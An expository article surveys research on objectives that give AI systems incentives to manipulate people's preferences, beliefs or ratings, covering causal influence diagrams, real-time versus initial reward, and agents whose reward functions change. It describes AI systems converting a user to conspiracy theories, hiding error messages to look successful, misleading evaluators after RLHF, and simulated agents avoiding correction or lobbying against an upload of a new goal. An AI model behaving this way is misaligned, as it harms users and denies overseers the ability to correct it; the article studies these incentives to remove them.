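# Removing incentives to manipulate human preferences through objective and incentive design

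## How an objective can reward changing what people want

In AI safety research, incentive design means choosing a system's training goal, and the feedback that defines it, so that the system gains nothing from harmful behaviour such as manipulating people's preferences. Developers train many AI systems to satisfy people. A recommender system, for example, picks posts and videos that users will click on, and a chatbot produces answers that users will rate highly. Such a system can score better by serving people well, but also by changing them so that they want something easier to supply or judge its work more kindly.

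The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the best strategy for an algorithm that chooses social media posts to maximise clicks is to make users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be predictable in what they click. It is hard to establish whether current recommenders do this. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the claim bold and surprising. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that platforms keep their algorithms private and would suffer if anyone demonstrated manipulation. Their own evidence is indirect. Companies have had to down-rank angry posts and clickbait, which fits the idea that the algorithms had learned to favour them.

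### Agents, rewards and feedback

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy world where the agent pushes objects around a grid, and the reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards the largest expected total reward. The quantity that training increases is the agent's objective.

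Developers can't measure helpfulness directly, so they learn the reward function from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. The usual model gives the probability of picking A over B as σ(β(G(A) − G(B))). Here G is the total reward the person assigns to an output, β measures how reliably the person picks the output with the higher reward, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With enough comparisons, developers can infer G from the choices, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In practice, they train a second model on the comparisons and use it in place of the person for the rest of training.

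Companies now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Some developers would like to train directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which are free to collect, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that this can teach a model to manipulate users for approval.

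Working backwards to G only works if the person knows what happened and G doesn't change. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), current practice makes the second assumption, both when developers fix one set of values as the target and when a personalised assistant aims at whatever it currently infers its user wants. But people's preferences do change, and Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) collects decades of findings that show this. Hunger changes how impatient people are. After a hard choice, people often come to value the option they took more than before. They like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two figures give the same information. If wording alone can do that, even asking people what they prefer can shape their answer.

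### One action, two scores

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changes in what a person wants. In the model, θ_t is the person's cognitive state at time t, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate the agent's behaviour. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action in the same circumstances can score well under one θ and badly under another. The agent's action at time t can change the outside world and also θ at the next step.

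R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would return if someone ran it on the person in state θ. It reflects the person's biases and any misinformation they believe, and it may not express their deepest values.

A designer then has to decide which θ should score which action. One answer seems almost too obvious to state: score each moment by the preferences the person holds at that moment, and add up the results. Write R(a; θ) for the score of action a under θ, leaving out the state of the outside world. Over a horizon of H steps, the objective is

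R(a_0; θ_0) + R(a_1; θ_1) + R(a_2; θ_2) + …, with H terms in all.

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The objective of a recommender trained on clicks with reinforcement learning is close to it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

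| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts with his original preferences. If the system plans one step ahead, influencing him costs 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Over two steps influence comes to −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for doing nothing, so it still does not pay. Over three steps it comes to 100, against 30. From there each further step of influence adds 100 and each further step of restraint adds 10. For any horizon longer than two steps, then, the best policy under real-time reward is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted. (Longer horizons do not always favour influence; in this example they do.)

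The sum counts Bob's objection only once, because from the second step on he scores the influence by his altered preferences, which favor it. If all three steps were scored by his original preferences, influence would be worth −300 in total and restraint 30. If all three were scored by his altered preferences, influence would be worth 300 and restraint −300. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. Real-time reward resolves the ambiguity by letting the agent choose, through its own actions, which preferences are used to score most of the steps.

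A defender of real-time reward might accept the result and argue that Bob should be converted because, if the numbers are right, he would be much more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument assumes that a person's good over time is a sum of moments, and that 100 points for one self measure the same thing as 100 points for another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A subtler defence is that the numbers are wrong. If Bob truly minded being converted, his original self should report a loss that grows with the horizon and is large enough to outweigh the gain. But then the altered Bob could inflate his scores in return, and the two selves would keep raising their numbers forever. I think these replies leave open whether conversion could ever be good for Bob, but a defender of real-time reward has to argue for that separately, because adding up the rewards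 assumes it.

### Wants, beliefs and ratings

Because θ includes everything that affects a person's evaluations, it does not distinguish between three ways an agent can gain, and the difference matters for remedies. The agent can change what the person wants, as with Bob. It can change what the person believes about the outcome. It can also change the rating the person gives, even if their wants and beliefs stay the same.

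*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) isolates the role of belief. In its model, the person's reward function never changes, but the person sees only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant can hide the error message. The user then sees a clean screen, which could mean that the assistant left the system untouched or that it hid a failure. If the user reads clean screens optimistically, their comparisons will favour the run with the hidden error. Training on those comparisons recovers the average of G over the events the user thinks possible given what they saw, rather than G itself, so the resulting policy maximises how good things look to the user.

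Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the person but isn't best by the true reward must show at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is leading the person to overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. The second, overjustification, is giving up true reward to make a good impression.

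Something like this happens with real language models and human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After ordinary RLHF, which was not intended to make the models persuasive, they were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18.3% on programming problems.

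Ratings can change without any change in what people want. For example, flattery may win a thumbs-up from a user who knows the answer was mediocre. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. They include cases that involve no psychology, such as an agent that replaces the manufacturer's update to its reward function with its own. They treat tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with the information it receives, and propose different remedies for each.

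Later methods also differ in which of these gains they block. If a designer scores the software installation by the preferences the user held beforehand, changing the user's preferences no longer raises the score, but hiding the error message still does, because it doesn't change those preferences.

Usage data suggest that ratings are an especially poor guard against false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Where distortion had visibly occurred, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if their value judgements or actions had been distorted. Users in the latter group often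 expressed regret. People can mark down a change they notice, but those who adopt a false belief do not recognise it as false. These data are limited because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

### Influence, manipulation and incentive

Influence is the broadest of these terms. An agent influences a person when the person's preferences or beliefs develop differently than they would have under a baseline policy, which Carroll and colleagues take to be doing nothing. By this measure, a good teacher influences every pupil, and a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn must influence them to be useful.

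Manipulation is narrower, and researchers dispute its definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing accounts use four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They regard covertness as probably necessary. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. Manipulation does not require falsehood. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real recent crashes. Some researchers would count every intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids the need to judge harm but puts the mathematics program in the same category as the conspiracy recommender.

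An objective creates a manipulation incentive when the agent could score higher by changing a person's preferences, beliefs or feedback. Researchers can often rule out such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the situation. An incentive doesn't show what the system is thinking or guarantee that it will manipulate anyone, since it may have too little data, training or ability to find the higher-scoring strategy. Influence can also occur without an incentive. An agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible may well change someone's preferences, but the change does nothing for its score. Carroll and colleagues use the term "incentives for reward influence" more broadly, for any objective whose best policies all change how the person's reward function develops, even as a side effect. Researchers can therefore disagree on whether an objective creates an incentive while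 agreeing on everything the agent will do.

### Why not write down the right preferences?

It is hard to avoid these problems by deciding which preferences are good and rewarding the agent for serving those. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call listing the good preferences an "unenviable task". For some beliefs and attitudes, such as political views, there may be no defensible ranking from better to worse, or it may be wrong for a company to enforce one. Even where a defensible ranking exists, people may not trust the designers to state it correctly.

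Carroll and colleagues add an argument from their own example. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise, which energises her, or it can do nothing. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and she endorses nudges even for times when she is tired. These scores are the same as Bob's. Many people who would protect Bob from the recommender would be glad for Diana to be nudged, although others will find the trainer paternalistic. A general rule that uses only the scores and the dynamics has to treat the two cases alike, so if they deserve different treatment, it must get one of them wrong.

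One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt this is practical, because a system on social media would need the relevant detail for every hobby, travel plan and political party that its choices might nudge someone towards. Learning a person's "true" preferences from behaviour would require an accurate model of all that person's biases, and earlier work has shown that one cannot in general infer biases and values together from behaviour alone. The alternative is to question the person when they are fully informed and calm, an ideal state that no one ever reaches. Including θ in the description of the world does not help either, because the designer still has to choose whose θ to score with.

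Farquhar and colleagues would not write the ranking. They aim for an agent with no systematic incentive to steer people's preferences in any direction, good or bad. Such an agent would still influence people as a side effect of its work, but not as a means to a higher score.

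## Finding manipulation incentives with causal diagrams

The usual tool for ruling out a manipulation incentive is the causal influence diagram, which designers can draw before they build anything. The diagram shows what the agent decides, what information it has when deciding, what its decision can affect and which quantity it maximises. It leaves out the agent's internal workings, so the same analysis applies to a small program and a large neural network, provided each is good enough at maximising its objective.

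### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions. Diamonds are utilities, the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. Circles (chance nodes) are other relevant variables, such as a user's opinions. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, a solid arrow into a circle or diamond means that the node it comes from may causally affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when making that decision. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

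A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, which only allows for an effect. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, then X cannot affect Y.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. In the diagram, arrows run from the decision to attendance and to test performance, from attendance to test performance, and from student illness to attendance. The lecturer would benefit if fewer students fell ill, but putting the lecture online doesn't affect illness. It does affect attendance, which the lecturer can use to influence test performance.

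Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable whenever it would score higher if it could set that variable at will, even if it had no means of doing so. A chess program therefore always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. Carey and colleagues count only the influence that an agent can exert through its own decision.

### The definition and the path test

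Let U be the agent's total utility, c what the agent knows when it decides, and π* an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected utility. For an alternative decision d, let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if the agent kept to its policy but X took the value X_d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are some c that can occur and some d for which

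E_π*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c].

The definition tests whether the agent's expected score would change if X took the value that a different decision would have produced, with everything else changing only as a result of X. If the score would change under every optimal policy, the agent's effect on X matters to its score. Carey and colleagues called this a control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such influence from side effects.

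We can rule out an incentive without calculating these expectations. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path, a chain of arrows followed forwards, runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If none leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive.

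Conversely, for any diagram that contains such a path, one can build a case in which the incentive exists. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each node on the path copy the node before it, and set all the others to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would drop to 0. Therefore, no test based only on the arrows could correctly rule out the incentive in more diagrams than this one does.

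### Rewarding predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a recommender that picks posts for a social media user. In the ordinary design, the score is the number of clicks. In the redesign, a model of the user's original opinions predicts how many clicks the chosen posts would get, and that prediction is the score. The diagrams for the two designs differ in two arrows.

| Arrow | Actual clicks | Predicted clicks |
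|---|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of original opinions | yes | yes |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | yes | yes |
| Model of original opinions → posts shown (dotted) | yes | yes |
| Posts shown → influenced opinions | yes | yes |
| Posts shown → score | yes | yes |
| Influenced opinions → score | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions → score | no | yes |

In the ordinary design, a path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the score, so the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For instance, Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. In the redesign, no path runs from the influenced opinions to the score. The new arrow from the model to the score does not create another path from the posts, because the recommender's choice of posts cannot change a model of what the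 user thought beforehand.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, an online critique of the redesign, gives a numerical example. The recommender fixes a sequence of five posts in advance, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking any cat post and a 40% chance of clicking a first panda post, but clicking that first panda post makes them so keen on pandas that they click every later one. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so the ordinary recommender shows pandas.

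To apply the definition, we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinion of pandas they would have had after a sequence of cats. Each panda post now has a 40% chance of a click, and the expected total falls from 2 to about 0.66. The two sides of the formula differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion of pandas. The redesigned recommender predicts all five clicks from the user's original opinion. Its expected total is 0.66 for pandas and 0.97 for cats, so it shows cats.

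This works only if the click predictor leaves out the effect of changed opinions. A predictor trained on ordinary browsing histories could learn that people who have just read about pandas click on more pandas, and the incentive would return. Carey and colleagues propose a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on users who have each seen a single post. The commenter replies that posts are not independent, and that one post per user leaves so little data that recommendations may get much worse. Real recommenders also pool clicks from many similar users, which makes it hard to separate the opinions a person started with from those that earlier recommendations gave them.

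### What the path test can miss

The redesigned recommender still influences people, because the diagram keeps the arrow from posts to influenced opinions. If every available post would change people's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever post it picks. The designers accepted this point in their reply to Armstrong and Gorman.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem goes beyond side effects. They describe a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the player blames the defeat on the weapon and buys one. Suppose the designer instead scores the matching system by the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons. The expensive weapon is a flashy mace, no better than the cheap longsword. Losing to the mace raises it in the player's ranking but also begins to teach the player how to use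 one. These changes always occur together in the matches the system observes, so the data cannot show which one leads to the purchase. If the predictor attributes the purchase to the skill, it will forecast a mace sale even when given the original ranking, and the system will keep choosing opponents with maces. If the expensive weapon were another sword, both opponents would teach the same skill and the redesign would work.

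In the diagram for this game, the changed ranking has no path to the score, but the player's skill does, and skill carries much of the same information. Carey and colleagues warned of such proxies in their original proposal. A designer therefore has to find every variable through which a changed mind could affect the score, which is much harder than checking one node labelled "opinions".

The test can also give false positives. If users clicked on the same posts regardless of their opinions, the diagram would still contain a path through those opinions, even though the system would have no incentive to influence them. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent. The definition also covers only optimal policies, and training may not produce one.

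### More than one decision

A recommender or chatbot makes many decisions, and the path test covers only one. The simplest remedy is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but this hides what the agent stands to gain at each step. The alternative is to examine one decision at a time and fix the policy for all later decisions. Under a fixed policy, the value of each later decision follows from what the agent knows at the time, so the decision becomes a chance node and the path test applies again. Paths can now run through the agent's own future actions. For example, today's post can change what a user likes, which changes what the recommender shows tomorrow and how many clicks it gets. The result of the test depends on which later policy the designer assumes.

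Everitt and colleagues add a rule for these longer diagrams. If every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, if a user's answers affect an assistant's score only by changing what the assistant does next, the assistant would gain from clearer answers but not from pushing the user towards a particular answer.

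Path tests for diagrams with several decisions are less complete than the test for a single decision. On the related problem of which observations are worth having, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) reports a complete test for "soluble" diagrams. In these diagrams, the agent making a later decision knows everything about earlier decisions and observations that is relevant to it, so a diagram in which the agent forgets useful information is not soluble.

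In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the analysis step by step to a training method that they test on language models. They prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Their method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. This removes those incentives, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a trick that would raise its reward several steps later. The agent can still gain by making the overseer think well of its current action. They also caution that a model may pursue multi-step tricks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training, even when reinforcement learning gives it no reason to.

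Other recent work uses the diagrams differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a diagram of its task before acting and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the agent's account of its choices, but the diagram is not evidence of which behaviour the agent's training rewarded. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the original analysis descriptive and aims instead to install incentives in a running agent and measure whether its behaviour changes. It points out that an incentive has no effect, however it is described, unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

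### Incentives and intentions

An incentive depends on the objective and the environment, and two systems with the same incentives may act for different reasons. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if he knew the car would be destroyed anyway.

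One example from the literature is a recommender that maximises watch-time. The user wants either comedy or drama, the recommender knows which, and the user watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Matching the preference and always showing addictive content are therefore both optimal policies.

The diagram can also include a node for the craving that addictive content produces. A recommender that always shows addictive content intends the craving, because if the craving were guaranteed, it could show only drama without losing watch-time. But there is no instrumental control incentive on the craving, because the definition requires the craving to matter under every optimal policy, and it doesn't matter under the matching policy. So a system can manipulate on purpose even when, by this strict definition, its objective gives it no incentive to do so. The path test is more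 cautious and still flags the craving, because a path runs from the choice of content through the craving to watch-time.

Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical condition applies to intention. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, so cutting the path removes the intention as well as the incentive. For intention, though, the diagram has to match the agent's own beliefs. If the agent has learned of a link that the designer left out, it can still intend the outcome.

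Since researchers can't easily read an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. It fixes an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model urged them to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

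Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence claiming to already know how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more fundamentally to inferring intentions from causal models, because what counts as wanting something is still open to negotiation even after researchers agree on a working definition of intention.

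*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tries to avoid the problem with wording by placing most of the incentive in the agent's working environment (documents, logs and deadlines) rather than in the prompt. It then compares how often agents take a permitted shortcut when it helps with the task and when it is useless. If they take it more often when it helps, this suggests that they take it because it is useful.

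## Judging future outcomes by present preferences

Bob's recommender gains from converting him because the converted Bob scores every step after the first. One remedy is to score future outcomes only by the preferences he holds now. Everitt and colleagues analyse this idea, called current-reward optimisation, for an agent whose reward function can change while it runs. They trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any of their own code, including the code that specified their goal.

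At time k, the agent looks up its current reward function, Θ_k, and simulates the states that each available plan would lead to, from S_{k+1} up to S_m. It scores all of these states with Θ_k, including those in which it expects its reward function to have changed, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step, it repeats the process with the reward function it has then.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected value of

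R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

A current-reward agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

So each term R(S_t; Θ_t) becomes R(S_t; Θ_k). The agent can't raise its score by changing Θ_k, because Θ_k is set before the agent acts. This reverses the result for Bob, since his present preferences favour leaving him alone. The recommender that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions uses the same idea.

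### Planning around a change of goal

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, once its reward function favours diamonds, push them out to make room. This is called time-inconsistency, and a designer has to decide whether the agent should take it into account.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" if it takes into account that a change to its reward function would change its later actions. Such an agent predicts that it will remove the rocks once its reward function changes. That outcome is worse by its present reward function, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Stephen Omohundro raised a similar worry in 2008, when he argued that capable AI systems would tend to protect their goals from modification.

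A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses each action as if it would control all its later actions and keep pursuing its present reward. It predicts a goal area full of rocks whether or not its reward function is about to change, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. When the change comes, it follows the new reward function. The idea comes from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that do not resist interruption.

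A version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld shows the difference. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Two tiles hold the values of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. A user corrects both values when the agent passes, but the agent can walk around the user.

An ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A TI-considering agent avoids the tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. It has no reason to make diamonds valuable, since its present reward function doesn't reward doing so. A TI-ignoring agent leaves the tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. This works because the user is in its path, as the agent has no reason to make a detour to be corrected.

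Which design is better depends on whether the greater danger is an accidental change to the reward function or an agent that resists deliberate changes. For an assistant that serves a person, resistance looks worse, since a TI-considering assistant would have a reason to stop its user from changing their mind. The training algorithm may determine which design results, even if no one chooses it deliberately. SARSA, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action according to its current estimates, and may be naturally TI-ignoring.

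### Three assumptions

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it carries no information about how the world will develop.
- It is state-based, meaning that the score of an outcome depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time.

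If all three conditions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function even if only privacy and state-based scoring hold.

Everitt and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when the assumptions fail. If other parties can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the reward function is informative, a TI-considering agent may alter it just because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. They accept that the assumptions will often hold only in part, and recommend judging each case separately.

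Privacy is a reasonable assumption for a program, because a number in a computer's memory does nothing until the program acts on it. But a person's preferences are not private in this sense, because the person acts on them too.

### When people act on what they want

Suppose an assistant helps Nina with her garden for six months. Nina now wants vegetables, but she will start to prefer flowers in month three if the assistant doesn't influence her. Her present preferences give 10 points to a month of vegetables and 0 to a month of flowers, and her later preferences reverse these scores. The assistant can spend part of the first month permanently putting her off flowers, but it would neglect the weeding and lose 4 points.

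The result depends on whether Nina plants what she likes or the assistant plants what it thinks best, using a gardening robot it controls.

| How the assistant scores the months | Who plants | Leave Nina alone | Put her off flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her preferences in each month | Robot or Nina | 60 | 56 |
| By her present preferences, TI-considering | Robot or Nina | 20 | 56 |
| By her present preferences, TI-ignoring | Robot | 60 | 56 |
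| By her present preferences, TI-ignoring | Nina | 20 | 56 |

When the robot plants the garden, the TI-ignoring assistant predicts six months of vegetables whatever Nina comes to want, so it doesn't try to influence her. When Nina plants, it correctly predicts that she will switch to flowers, which are worth nothing by her present preferences. The assistant can still ignore changes in its own goal, but it must account for changes in Nina's preferences to predict what she will plant. The causal diagram now has a path from the assistant's action through Nina's preferences and her planting to the score.

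An assistant that scored each month by Nina's preferences at the time would have left her alone in both cases. So judging by present preferences here creates an incentive to manipulate her that real-time reward doesn't. The incentive can be to change what she wants as well as to preserve it. If more weeding meant more vegetables, an assistant that judged by her present preferences would gain by making her fonder of weeding.

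Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a cooking game where a person and a robot make onion soup together. The person cares about the team's score and, slightly, about whether they put onions in pots or deliver soup. They grow to like whichever job they do. If they start out favouring only deliveries, handling a single onion moves them halfway to favouring only onions, and they may then prefer to make fewer deliveries. A robot that scores everything by the person's initial preferences therefore gains by blocking their way to the onions, even when an extra onion would raise the team's score.

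Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, found a leftover incentive of this kind in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory, and its reward function gives two points for a petrol car and one for an electric car. After its sixth action, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a new reward function that penalises petrol cars. The agent can delay their decision by lobbying them. Each step of lobbying reduces its output by one car in ten and delays the upload by L steps, where L is its lobbying power.

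Holtman's design compensates the agent at the moment of the upload with the total reward it could have expected under the old reward function minus the total it can expect under the new one, so the upload leaves its overall score unchanged. Holtman proves that this agent always takes the action it would take if its reward function were never going to change, much like a TI-ignoring agent. In a 25-step simulation, the compensated agent never lobbied, while an agent without compensation lobbied at every level of power above zero and prevented the upload when it had enough power.

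Holtman then gave the people one more response. If petrol production continues after the upload, they conclude that something has broken and, normally after three steps, disable the petrol machinery by force. In this world the compensated agent lobbied against the upload when L was between 0.4 and 0.8. To calculate its compensation, the agent simulates a future in which it ignores the upload and keeps building petrol cars. In that future the people's change of mind leads to the attack, so delaying that change protects petrol production. Compensation offsets the change to the agent's reward function, but not the effect of what people do after they change their minds.

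The lobbying disappeared at the tested powers of 1 and above, and Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard works better on a more powerful agent. But the simulated futures suggest, less encouragingly, that such an agent has no need to lobby before the upload. When one step of lobbying produces at least one step of delay, the agent can wait until the attack is imminent and then hold it off indefinitely. Holtman is unsure whether designers can ever fully suppress the leftover incentive in real cases. He argues that they can't simply penalise manipulation instead, because nobody can build a sensor that detects it clearly.

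### Preferences read only once

Carroll and colleagues also study a simpler objective, which reads the person's preferences once, at the start, and scores everything by them:

R(a_0; θ_0) + R(a_1; θ_0) + R(a_2; θ_0) + …, with H terms in all.

They call this initial reward. Developers come close to it when they learn a reward model from a person and then train an agent on long simulated conversations that the model scores. The garden and kitchen examples show that this objective can give the agent a reason to influence later preferences, even though it ignores them. It also causes other problems.

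One problem with judging future outcomes by present preferences is that it entrenches mistakes. Suppose developers build a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie and learn his preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will encourage those habits, even if Charlie would soon have come to question them.

Another problem is that the initial preferences may already be the product of influence. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, the best policy under his initial preferences is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers by chance, the system converts him again, because his recovered preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The objective protects whatever preferences Bob had when they were measured, whether he reached them by himself or an earlier recommender put them there.

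The opposite can also happen, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The best policy by his original preferences is to make him a poet and encourage him to remain one. His later self scores this life at −10 per step, but the objective doesn't count that score. An objective meant to respect Derek's original preferences thus leads the assistant to change them and leaves him unhappy for as long as the assistant runs.

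A defender could say that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance, and that an ambition is worth more than comfort. That may be a good reason to help him start, but it is a much weaker reason to keep pushing him once he wants to stop. Under this objective, the best policy would be to keep pushing however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues show that the later self's dissatisfaction can be made arbitrarily large without changing the best policy.

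### Reading the preferences again

The main reply to these cases is to read the preferences again at every step, as current-reward agents do. Carroll and colleagues also worked out the best policies for this version, which they consider essentially identical to the TI-ignoring agent.

The new reading limits the harm to Derek. The assistant still talks him into poetry, because his preferences at that moment favour it, but it stops encouraging him once he hates it. It doesn't treat his future regret as a reason to hold back. If his ambition returned after he gave up writing, the assistant would push him into poetry again.

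The fix helps Bob less. If he recovers by chance, the system now leaves him alone. But as long as he is a conspiracy theorist, he will want more conspiracy theories each time the system measures his preferences, and showing them to him keeps him as he is. Doing nothing would have returned him to his original outlook. Retraining a reward model every few months can fail for the same reason, since a user locked into a preference may express it again.

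It doesn't help Nina at all. The assistant put her off flowers in the first month, so the reading in month three shows that she still wants vegetables. This seems to confirm that the assistant is doing what she wants.

Rereading people's preferences also makes it harder for them to commit themselves in advance. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that follows her original preferences refuses, while one that rereads them places the order, and each does so whether she has carefully reconsidered or is having a moment of weakness.

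Planning as if today's preferences would last forever also causes practical problems. In another version of Holtman's factory, the agent stops production just before the upload to build extra petrol machinery that it never uses. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps awarding grants under a failed policy until the day the policy ends. The agent also skips maintenance on the electric machinery because it doesn't expect to need it, so the machinery breaks soon after the upload and production stops. An agent without compensation plans for the change and does the maintenance, but it also lobbies against the change.

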